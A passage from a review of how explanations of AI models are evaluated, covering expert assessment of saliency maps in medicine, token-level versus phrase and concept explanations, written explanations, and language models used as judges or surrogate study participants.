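| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 38.70 | 7.06 | 81.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 32.14 | 3.06 | 81.55 |

The advocates clearly preferred GPT-4o mini, while Qwen2.5-7B did best on most of the automatic metrics. Nair and Anish take this as evidence of the metrics' limitations, but the conflict is smaller than that suggests. Qwen's lead on ROUGE-1 is only 0.1, and the advocates' two favourite models have the two highest BERTScores on both datasets, though in the opposite order. Nair and Anish also acknowledge that an explanation scores lower on word-overlap metrics when its format differs from the reference.

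The advocates could judge whether the law applied to the facts and whether the conclusion followed, which takes legal training. But their ratings don't show that the model reached its prediction the way its explanation describes. The system predicts the outcome first, then writes an explanation using that outcome as one of the inputs. A high score for linking may simply mean that GPT-4o mini is good at justifying a given result.

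### Radiologists' outlines

Experts can outline the evidence in a medical image, and a program can then compare those outlines with many saliency maps. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) did this for seven saliency methods and ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three other radiologists drew their own, so that the researchers could compare how closely the maps and other experts matched the reference.

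Grad-CAM was the best method overall, but on average its maps overlapped with the reference about a quarter less than the second group's outlines did. In the Pointing Game, which checks only the highest-ranked point, Grad-CAM did 29% worse than the second group, with a confidence interval from 15% to 43%.

The overlap varied widely between findings, which the averages don't show. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference was about three quarters lower than the radiologists'. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM matched the reference much better than the second group of radiologists did. This is probably due more to the two groups drawing its borders so differently than to any particular strength of the method.

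Expert outlines can show that a saliency map missed its target without showing why. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier's detection score was 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the highest-scoring point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The classifier may have recognised these images partly by something other than the device, or it may have used the device and the map highlighted the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues note that when a map misses, it is difficult to know whether the model or the saliency method caused the error.

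A radiologist can't resolve this by looking harder, but knowing how Grad-CAM works provides a clue. Grad-CAM calculates importance on a coarse grid late in the network and then stretches the result over the whole image, so it would blur a thin tube even if the classifier relied on exactly that tube. Consistent with this, Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small, had complex shapes or occurred in several places.

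The researchers left pneumonia out of the comparison because it is a clinical diagnosis, not a radiological one. Physicians also need the patient's symptoms and test results to diagnose it, so no outline on the X-ray would count as the right answer. It takes some expertise to see that a comparison with outlines would be a mistake here.

### Clinicians' diagnoses

Ratings and outlines don't show whether a map improves an expert's own decisions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with an AI system's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the map added.

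The second increase was not significant. It amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875, and even those could have come from a third look at the scan, because the map always came last. The map may have added so little because, as Jin and colleagues point out, doctors must supply the reasoning behind it.

Maps might be more valuable when the AI is wrong, because an expert could notice that it relied on the wrong part of the image. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused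 the respiratory failure.

Each participant first saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps on the X-rays with the predictions. The table shows how accuracy changed from the starting level of 73.0%.

| AI model | Heatmap | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
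|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good. The heatmaps reduced that harm by only an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.2, so they may have undone more than half of it or made it slightly worse.

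The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. In one example, the heatmap highlighted the bones, outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

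The clinicians presumably all knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the error. They may have ignored the heatmap, seen it and trusted the prediction more, or not known that colour on the bones meant the prediction depended on the bones. Jabbour favours the last possibility, saying that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". In that case they lacked the second kind of knowledge, which a short lesson on heatmaps might provide. But the experiment doesn't separate the three causes, and a lesson would help less if clinicians deferred to the AI.

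*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* suggests a way to test whether experts use an explanation's content. Clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then with the AI's recommendation, and then with a list of how much each of the patient's characteristics had contributed to that recommendation. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the contributions among the characteristics. Experts checked beforehand that none of the shuffled lists happened to describe a rare but plausible patient.

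The false lists serve the same purpose as random highlights in forward simulation. They could also show when experts with good accuracy are deferring to the AI system, because an expert who follows an accurate system without thinking will usually be right.

### One, three or ten experts

Experts are hard to recruit. Wang and colleagues report that Mechanical Turk workers earned a median of about two dollars an hour in 2017, which is too little to hire a physician or lawyer. Most of the evaluations above had one to three experts, though larger studies exist. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment on written explanations with 101 physicians in four groups.

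A study with many participants can still be uninformative. The review of medical imaging found only eight studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. The one it rates most rigorous had 118 participants, but they were not experts. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM maps as understandable and trustworthy, but did not test how the maps affected their diagnoses. In *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, doctors read about explainable AI and said whether it would "build your confidence" in such systems. Their answers show what they expect from explanations, which may differ from what they would gain.

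What a small panel can establish depends on the claim. Suppose every expert on a panel approves of a map, and we want to know how many other experts would. If a share $p$ of the profession would approve, a randomly chosen panel of $n$ experts is unanimous with probability $p^n$. The smallest share that is still compatible with a unanimous panel, at the usual 5% level, is

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

Finding a fault is easier, because only one person has to notice it. If a share $q$ of experts would notice a particular fault, the probability that at least one of the $n$ panel members notices it is $1 - (1-q)^n$. The last column of the table uses a fault that 30% of experts would notice.

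| Size of panel | Smallest share of experts who would approve, if the panel is unanimous | Chance that the panel finds the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | 37% | 66% |
| 10 | 74% | 97% |

One expert can point out that a passage about normal blood pressure doesn't support a diagnosis of heart failure, and anyone with the right training can check the objection, so a single expert is useful for finding faults early in development. But one expert's approval is almost no evidence of what the profession would think.

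Three experts are enough to show that experts disagree, as the three physicians did when they marked evidence for medical codes, but too few to measure the disagreement well. In that study, one person's habit of marking whole sentences had a large effect on the average. Even if three experts agree, most of their colleagues might disagree with them.

If ten experts chosen at random from a profession all approve of a saliency map, most of the profession probably would too. Ten colleagues from one hospital are weaker evidence because they may have learned the same habits from the same teachers. Their agreement could count for little more than that of one or two independent experts.

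In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about a quarter less time. But they had already seen every image once by then, so repetition could account for some of the improvement.

Even with a control group that saw no maps, three radiologists would be too few to show that maps help radiologists in general. If the maps had no effect and each reader were equally likely to do slightly better or slightly worse, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. With ten readers, at least nine would change in the same direction only about 2% of the time. More images can't make up for having few readers, for the same reason that repeated answers from one participant can't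 make up for having few participants.

Expert agreement with a saliency map is not evidence that the map is faithful, however many experts agree. In *Streamlit Application and Deep Learning Model for Brain Metastasis Monitoring*, a neuroradiologist, an oncologist and a neurosurgeon assessed heatmaps of brain tumours. The radiologist reported that the maps accurately highlighted the key lesions, and the researchers took this as support for the model's reliability. The specialists were well qualified to say that the coloured areas contained the lesions, but this shows only that the maps are plausible. Before consulting the specialists, the researchers could have scrambled the model's weights to check whether the maps depended on what it had learned.

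## Are single words and tokens the right unit for an explanation?

Scrambling a model's weights can show whether a saliency map depends on what the model has learned. But even a map that passes this test has only one number per token, which leaves out much of what an expert would want to know. The numbers don't show how words act together or what rule connects them to the output, and no token can represent something missing from the text.

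### How words combine

In "The plot was not bad", the occlusion scores for "not" and "bad" add up to 0.85, but removing both words lowers the probability of "positive" by only 0.25. The mismatch comes from an interaction, which is the part of the effect that occurs only when both words are present. To calculate it, take the probability with both words, subtract the probabilities with "not" only and "bad" only, and add back the probability with neither:

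$$0.80 - 0.65 - 0.10 + 0.55 = 0.60$$

Without the other word, "not" raises the probability by 0.10 and "bad" lowers it by 0.45. Adding the interaction gives 0.10 − 0.45 + 0.60 = 0.25, the correct total. Occlusion counts the interaction twice, because deleting either word removes it, so its total is 0.60 too high. The Shapley calculation gives half of the interaction to each word. That makes the total correct, but someone who sees a score of 0.40 for "not" can't tell whether the classifier treats it as a mildly positive word or as one that reverses "bad".

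Three numbers describe this example completely, but longer texts need far more because *n* tokens form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A text of 1,000 tokens has almost 500,000 pairs, without counting groups of three, so an explanation can show only the strongest ones.

Adding up token scores can't identify those pairs. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) looks for interactions in eight versions of the language model Gemma 3, using prompts such as one about revenue growth that management expects "to decelerate less than previously feared". It notes that a sum of signed scores ranks a pair low when the two scores cancel, and that methods with one score per token miss such pairs. If "not" scored 0.4 and "bad" scored −0.4, their sum would be zero even if the phrase decided the output. But the experiment checks whether the method finds the pairs that people marked, so it measures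 plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Word pieces and long prompts

Tokens can also be too small to interpret. If a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", removing "un" leaves "watchable", which is mild praise, and removing "watch" leaves "unable". The scores then measure the effect of turning one word into another. A program can add up the scores of the pieces, but with occlusion the sum can be wrong for the same reason as in "not bad", so it is safer to remove the whole word.

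Occlusion is slow on a prompt of thousands of tokens, and many of the scores may be close to zero. For example, if the prompt states a fact twice, deleting a word from one statement may change nothing because the other remains.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets users divide a text into segments of any size and calculates one score for each. If "not bad" is a single segment, occlusion gives it 0.25, which is the correct effect of removing the phrase. Participants in the paper's user study perceived such explanations as more useful than those from two automatic methods, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped them do anything better. The choice of segments also limits what users can learn from the map. If a hospital's letterhead is in the same segment as the patient's symptoms, a high score for that segment won't show which of the two the model used.

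### What a clinician would ask

Suppose a model flags a patient for depression because of the note "She is sad and has had trouble with her sleep since Monday", and the saliency map marks "sad" and "sleep". A physician can confirm that both words are relevant, as the physician who rated phrases for medical codes did. But a clinician making a diagnosis wants to know which diagnostic criterion the patient meets and how long she has met it.

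The map doesn't answer the first question because "sleep" is not a symptom. The word would also appear in "her sleep is normal". The clinician needs to know whether the model recognised insomnia, a concept that many phrases can express. Sheth and colleagues' knowledge graph would supply such concepts.

The second question depends on "since Monday". If the guideline requires two weeks of symptoms, the patient doesn't yet meet the criterion. A map that leaves "Monday" pale suggests that the model ignored the duration, but a reader will notice only if they think to check. If the note gave no duration, the map would have nothing to colour, even though the missing information should stop the clinician from making the diagnosis.

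Token scores also fail to show a rule that counts symptoms. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a note lists at least three symptoms and 0 otherwise. In a note with exactly three, removing any symptom changes the output, so occlusion gives each a score of 1. In a note with four, removing any one changes nothing, so all four score 0. The Shapley values are one third each in the first note and one quarter each in the second. The model applied the same rule to both notes, but nobody could work out the rule from either map.

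*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, suggests that explanations in healthcare may need to connect the patient's history, the clinical evidence, the uncertainty and the possible diagnoses. These connections link different parts of a record, so larger units would probably express them better than single words or tokens.

### Pairs of words and pairs of phrases

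The thesis compares single tokens with pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases on two tasks that involve two texts. In one task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the other, it decides whether evidence supports a claim. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A list of tokens might contain "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A pair of phrases can connect "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim with "Los Angeles County" in the evidence, which is the step a reader would need to check.

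To find the phrases, a program scores pairs of tokens across the two texts, then groups strongly connected tokens using an algorithm that detects clusters in networks. The experiment covered all 12 combinations of two models (BERT and BART), two datasets and three attribution techniques. Each kind of explanation had the same limit on distinct tokens, so that phrases couldn't do better just by showing more text.

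Phrases did best on sufficiency in seven of the 12 combinations, and they agreed better with human annotations than single tokens did. On comprehensiveness, single tokens did best in seven combinations and pairs of tokens in the other five. Phrases probably did worse there because a readable phrase includes words such as "in" and "the", which use up part of the allowance although removing them hardly affects the model. On the fact-checking data, which has longer texts, pairs and phrases had trouble beating random choices on sufficiency.

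The thesis also tested which explanations made a model's output easier to predict. Phrases did best in nine of the 12 combinations, raising the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 7.9 points over no explanation. But the predictor was another neural network, which also saw the explanations during the test. It may have learned to infer the output from the marked phrases, as people can when they see a saliency map. The thesis did not test whether phrases help people more than tokens do.

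### Concepts inside the model

Concept explanations use patterns in the model's internal numbers as their units instead of words. A program looks for directions in these numbers that recur across many texts, treats each as a concept, and calculates how much it contributed to the output. To show what a concept means, the program can list the words that activate it most. In a model that guesses people's professions from short biographies, the list for one concept was "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel". A token-level saliency map would have to score these words separately in every biography.

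Other concepts are harder to name. The list for one concept in the same model included "paris", "mit", "france" and "vincent". Identifying this concept as important may be a faithful explanation, but the reader still has to guess what the concept is.

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models in place of people to test whether such explanations make a classifier predictable. The language model typically received 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 more texts that came without explanations. The classifier had misclassified half of all the texts.

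Explanations made no detectable difference with the real class names, probably because the simulator could recognise a surgeon's biography without help. The explanations clearly helped when the researchers replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Overall, two of the five methods for finding concepts ranked below giving no explanation. Poché and colleagues didn't compare concepts with token maps, and they acknowledge that people might rank the methods differently.

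### Putting the map into sentences

A program can also keep the token scores and describe them in words. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of doing this in *Saliency Map Verbalization*. In the first, they inserted the highest-scoring words and phrases into fixed sentences. In the second, they gave GPT-3.5 the text and its scores and asked it to explain them.

Ten people with a background in computational linguistics predicted BERT's output for 80 movie reviews and 120 news articles while looking at an explanation. All the explanations came from integrated gradients, so they differed only in presentation. Participants also rated the helpfulness of each explanation from 1 to 7.

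| Explanation | Reviews: correct predictions | Reviews BERT got wrong: correct predictions | Reviews: helpfulness | News: correct predictions | News BERT got wrong: correct predictions | News: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured map | 90.8% | 74.5% | 4.73 | 79.8% | 70.2% | 5.26 |
| Fixed sentences | 87.5% | 63.9% | 4.46 | 79.5% | 69.4% | 4.65 |
| GPT-3.5's text | 94.1% | 84.7% | 5.80 | 77.6% | 64.5% | 5.63 |

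People found GPT-3.5's texts the most helpful on both tasks, but made slightly fewer correct predictions with them on the news articles. The texts did well on movie reviews, especially where BERT was wrong, but this may be partly because they revealed the answer. The researchers deleted the predicted label and close synonyms from the texts, but a sentence such as "These words are associated with positive emotions and experiences" still practically names it. Nobody made predictions without an explanation, so we don't know how much any of the three helped.

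The translation into words also added errors. GPT-3.5 changed "good premise" to "bad premise" in one explanation. In its texts about movie reviews, it interpreted negative scores correctly only 72.5% of the time, apparently because it confused a negative score with negative sentiment. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

GPT-3.5 also tended to leave out high-scoring words that readers wouldn't expect to matter, such as function words. This makes the explanation more plausible, but an unexpected word with a high score may be the best sign that a model has learned something wrong. The fixed sentences can't misstate the scores, but they too can mention only some of the words. Feldhus and colleagues found these sentences easier to understand than the coloured map overall, but also repetitive and less helpful.

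### Captions that raise trust

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested captions written by a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed 128 people seven explanation graphics, including a text heatmap, a heatmap of a circuit board and several charts of tabular data. Everyone rated each graphic with and without a caption, in one of two orders. The captions described what the AI did, how to read the graphic and what the graphic showed in that case.

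On five-point scales, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The text heatmap, which explained how a model guessed someone's job from a biography, gained least from a caption. Perceived understanding rose by 0.19 points, and the increase in trust was not significant. People felt they understood this graphic best overall, so a caption had less to add.

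The study didn't test whether participants understood the model better. The increase in trust was almost entirely associated with the increase in perceived understanding. This would happen if the captions taught people something or if they only made the model sound credible. Truss and colleagues mention both possibilities and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

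The captions give some reason to suspect the second. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to include relevant accuracy improvements, and the caption for the circuit board cited an earlier study in which heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That could increase someone's trust even if they didn't know what the colours meant, and it doesn't show whether the prediction for this board is correct.

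### Explanations a model writes about itself

A language model can explain its own answer without a saliency map. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict what the model will do next. Twenty-eight participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation of the original answer and then with it. The related questions might replace a key term, change "all" to "some" or add a relevant fact.

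Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. This is weak evidence for Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people. The results table covers 700 questions in each phase, so the improvement is 14 answers. If the answers were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is larger than the improvement. Nobody repeated the task without an explanation, so practice could also have helped. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, and the rise had little connection to whether people's answers were correct.

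Participants did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that is persuasive but uninformative about the model's next answer.

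### The cost of saying more

Explanations richer than single words are easier to read but harder to check. If a map marks "sad", a program can delete the word and run the model again. If the model writes that the patient shows persistent low mood, there is nothing to delete, because that sentence isn't in the input. When sentences describe a map, evaluators need to check both that the scores are faithful to the model and that the sentences are faithful to the scores.

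The doctoral thesis describes a common test for written explanations. A program inserts a word into the input, and if this changes the prediction, the new explanation should mention the word. Suppose adding "chronic" to a patient's note changes the diagnosis, but the explanation still mentions only sadness and poor sleep. The explanation fails because it omits something that affected the output. An explanation that mentions "chronic" passes, even if the rest of its reasoning is invented. Critics therefore argue that such tests measure only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other.

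In the thesis, this conflict between readability and faithfulness also appeared within a single system, which explains in writing why a fact-checking model is uncertain. The explanations are based on pairs of phrases that agree with or contradict each other. One version of the system steers the language model's attention towards these phrases while it writes, and the other only lists them in the prompt. The first produced more faithful explanations, but people found the second more helpful.

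Readers depend less on an explanation when they can check it against something else. In a fact-checking study in the thesis, participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% opened both every time. Some used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Checking the evidence protects readers from false claims about it, but can't show them whether the explanation describes what the model did.

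### When a single word is enough

Token scores are still useful when a model relies on a single word it should ignore. Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise depression from clinical notes, and many notes about depressed patients end with "cc: psychiatry". The model could learn to rely on the referral instead of the symptoms. A map that gives "psychiatry" the highest score would reveal this, and a developer can confirm it by deleting the line and running the model again. In the tests with planted shortcuts, the best methods found nearly all the single tokens that decided the label.

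A written explanation of the same prediction might describe the patient's sadness and poor sleep and never mention the last line. It would be easier to read and closer to how a clinician thinks, but it would hide the leak.

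## Can language models stand in for human evaluators?

A developer can test a single word by deleting it, but someone has to read an explanation to judge whether it is clear or helps with a task. Language models can read explanations too, usually at a lower cost than people, and researchers have tried three ways of using them in place of human evaluators.

An LLM judge reads an explanation and rates it, as a person would on a questionnaire. A surrogate participant does the task from a user study, such as predicting an output with the help of an explanation. The third substitute is a smaller model that researchers train on thousands of human ratings to predict how people would rate a new explanation.

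The judge and the trained model replace people's opinions, while the surrogate participant replaces their performance. In studies with people, opinions often didn't match performance, so a model that imitated human raters perfectly could still give high ratings to explanations that don't help anyone.

### Ratings from a judge

In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of models trained on tabular data, such as one that predicts which telephone customers will cancel. The explanations came from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which looks for small changes to the input that would reverse the prediction. GPT-5.4 rated eight qualities from 1 to 7, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much the explanation helps someone take the right next step). The researchers prompted it to answer as a developer, a data scientist,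 a manager or an end user.

Forty-eight people recruited online rated six explanations of one customer's case. The main analysis used the four text-only explanations. For each explanation and quality, the researchers paired people's average rating with GPT-5.4's. The correlation across the 32 pairs was 0.69.

This figure mixes agreement about which explanation is better with agreement that explanations are clearer than they are actionable. GPT-5.4 rated explanations much higher for clarity than for actionability, with averages of 5.70 and 2.89 over the full set. If people's ratings show the same difference, the correlation will be fairly high even when the judge prefers the wrong explanation. Suppose people give two explanations 6 and 5 for clarity, and 3 and 2 for actionability. A judge that gives them 5 and 6 for clarity, and 2 and 3 for actionability, prefers the wrong one both times,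 but its ratings still have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the human ones.

Choosing between explanations requires the judge to agree with people on each quality separately. The correlations between the judge's rankings and the human ones ranged from 1.00 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability, where the judge nearly reversed the human order. But each correlation is based on only four explanations, and a judge that ordered four explanations at random would reach a correlation of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8 a third of the time. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these figures exploratory, and neither the perfect correlations nor the near reversal is strong evidence.

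The faithfulness ratings rest on more data. For SHAP and LIME, the researchers compared the judge's ratings with the results of a deletion test and found a correlation of −0.13, so the ratings were almost unrelated to how the model's output changed when the important features were removed. The ratings did correlate with stability (how similar an explanation stays when the input changes slightly), with correlations between 0.66 and 0.75.

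That doesn't show that GPT-5.4 can detect stability. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and also rated as more faithful. The prompt named the method, and the choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings in the full set. GPT-5.4 may have rated the methods mostly by reputation, as many data scientists did when they had to choose between conflicting explanations. An experimenter could check this by swapping the method names in the prompt.

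A judge that has only the text and the explanation can no more see what the model computed than a human rater can.

### Asking what would happen

A judge can do better when it has everything it needs to work out the answer. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of requests that a system of fixed rules had denied. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough to refuse the application. A language model explains that the assets are too high, which is true. The family brings its assets under the limit, applies again and is refused because of the home.

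Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the request stays the same. Once a language model has listed those facts, a program can compute this exactly by trying the changes against the rules. In six of the seven rule systems tested, when several reasons applied, an explanation that named only one correct reason was almost never recourse-valid.

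Three LLM judges then each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. They saw the case, the rules and the decision, and were asked whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the cited facts would get the request allowed, and how good the explanation was overall. The last three columns of the table show how often, in randomly picked pairs, a judge rated a recourse-valid explanation above one that was not. Ties count as half, and guessing would give 0.5.

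| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correctness | Correctness rating | Outcome rating | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges gave nearly every explanation a high rating when asked whether it was correct. Those ratings were often right, because most of the reasons were true. But the ratings barely differed between explanations that named a reason the rules had actually applied and explanations that did not.

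Two of the judges did very well when asked about the outcome. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality without first thinking about the outcome, its figure fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the same 700 explanations. A vague question about quality may therefore work better after a precise one.

Qwen3.8-27B did much worse on the outcome question, but only a comparison with the exact answers could show this. People need a judge only when they can't compute the answers themselves, and then they don't know which judge to trust. This is less of a problem when the new task resembles one with known answers, because a judge that does well on seven sets of eligibility rules will probably do well on an eighth.

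The method is harder to apply to saliency maps, where the judge would have to predict whether the classifier would still call the review negative without the word "Friday". A prompt can hold the housing rules but not the classifier's millions of learned numbers, so the judge would have to guess.

### Agreement with experts

The case for replacing human evaluators is strongest where they are hardest to recruit, which usually means experts. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group saw 25 questions from its field, such as how to manage a disease through diet. For each question, the experts and GPT-4 chose the better of two answers written by older language models and gave a reason. The answers offered advice rather than explanations of a model,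 but judging either takes the same kind of professional knowledge.

| Compared with the experts' overall preference | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Other experts | 75% | 72% |

Guessing would produce 50% agreement. The experts disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time, so no judge could have come close to 100%, and GPT-4 was roughly halfway between guessing and another expert. Telling it to act as an expert raised agreement by four points in each field, which is one question out of 25, so there is little reason to think that a persona supplies expertise. On which answer was clearer, the persona lowered agreement with the psychologists from 70% to 40%, though those figures come from only about ten questions. These results are also a reason for caution about the managers and end users whom GPT-5.4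 imitated in *XAI-Arena*, because that paper averaged its comparison with people over all four roles.

The written reasons are more informative than the percentages. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it told someone what disorder they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. A dietitian objected that another did not warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and tended to prefer the more detailed answer, while the experts often wanted a shorter one that a patient could follow.

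Szymanski and colleagues also asked lay people to make the same choices, and the lay people agreed with GPT-4 more than the experts did. The researchers suspect this is because developers tune their models mostly on lay people's preferences. If so, an LLM judge is a better substitute for lay raters, who are already cheap to hire, than for experts. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably notice the missing warning about diabetes. But testing its medical knowledge wouldn't show whether it shares a profession's priorities, such as how much to tell an anxious patient.

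### A model trained on human ratings

A general language model has to predict what people like in an explanation without being trained on their ratings. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues trained a model on such ratings in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper. They had 24 people rate explanations of image classifiers, covering 1,000 images and 20 methods, most of which produce saliency maps. The participants answered six questions on a five-point scale, such as whether the explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand.

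The resulting system, PASTA, uses an existing model that handles both pictures and text to turn the image and its overlaid map into a list of numbers. A small network trained on the ratings then turns that list into a predicted score. The researchers tested PASTA on images and methods absent from its training data. This test is demanding, and it is relevant because developers would want to evaluate new methods.

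The best version of PASTA made predictions that correlated with human ratings at 0.50 on whether the explanation matched the participant's own, and at 0.25 on whether it was easy to understand. A single human annotator scored 0.84 and 0.72. The annotator's figures are slightly inflated because the comparison is with the most common of five ratings, one of which is the annotator's own. Even so, PASTA is far from replacing a person's rating of an individual map. Comparing two methods requires an average over many maps, in which PASTA's errors might partly cancel out.

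The question that PASTA predicts best is close to a definition of plausibility. Kazmierczak and colleagues show what can happen when someone optimises for it. They took a method called RISE, which covers random parts of an image and ranks these masks by how strongly the classifier still recognises the class, and changed the ranking to

$$w = \lambda\, S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{class}}$$

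Here $S_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's score, $S_{\text{PASTA}}$ is the predicted human rating, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In one of the paper's two examples, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 improved the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut a measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. The map began to mark areas that had played no part before and left out others. In the other example, faithfulness hardly changed. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, faithfulness fell slightly in the first example and rose slightly in the second.

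Kazmierczak and colleagues therefore advise against optimising for the rating alone. A program that predicts ratings could speed up the shift towards persuasive explanations that Herman feared, because a method can query it thousands of times to produce a single map.

### Doing the task instead of rating

Surrogate participants avoid part of this problem, because their score depends on what they can do with the explanation. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five published user studies and gave the tasks to 14 language models. They tested whether the models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had, but did not expect the average scores to match, because earlier research had found that language models reproduce the direction of an effect better than its size.

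A language model standing in for people can rank explanations correctly even when all its scores are wrong. Suppose people predict a classifier's output correctly 70% of the time with saliency map A and 62% with map B, while the model scores 90% with A and 84% with B. The model's scores are 20 points too high for A and 22 points too high for B. Most of that error is shared, so it cancels in the comparison and A still ranks first. If the model had scored 93% with B, its error for B would have been 31 points, and B would have ranked first.

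In general, let $\mu_H$ be the human average for an explanation and $\epsilon$ the surrogate's error, so that the surrogate's average is $\mu_H + \epsilon$. The order of explanations $i$ and $j$ is safe if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_H(i) - \mu_H(j)|$$

In the first case, the errors differ by 2 points and the human averages differ by 8, so the condition holds. In the second case, the errors differ by 11 points, so it fails. Even when the condition fails, the surrogate can still rank A and B in the same order as humans do. If it scored 95% with A and 70% with B, the errors would differ by 17 points, but A would still lead, by 25 points instead of 8.

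The condition explains when surrogates can work, but checking it requires the human averages that the surrogate was meant to replace. It also suggests that surrogates are least reliable for close comparisons. Kenny and colleagues found some support for this in 26 pairs of experimental conditions from four of the studies. More of the 14 models tended to reproduce the direction of a difference between people's averages when that difference was larger (correlation 0.54).

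### Results for the five studies

The table gives the correlation between the human ranking and the models' rankings, averaged over the 14 models. For the loan study, the value instead measures whether a model was less willing to make larger changes, as people were.

| Participants' task | What people did best with or preferred | Average correlation | Models with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
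| Learn a rule from examples and apply it | Examples of changes that reverse the outcome, then causes, then no explanation | 0.71 | 13 of 14 |
| Decide whether someone earns over $50,000 | Similar cases, then no AI, then LIME scores | 0.67 | 14 of 14 |
| Rate how likely they are to see a recommended film | Six conditions, with ratings by similar users near the top | 0.76 | 14 of 14 |
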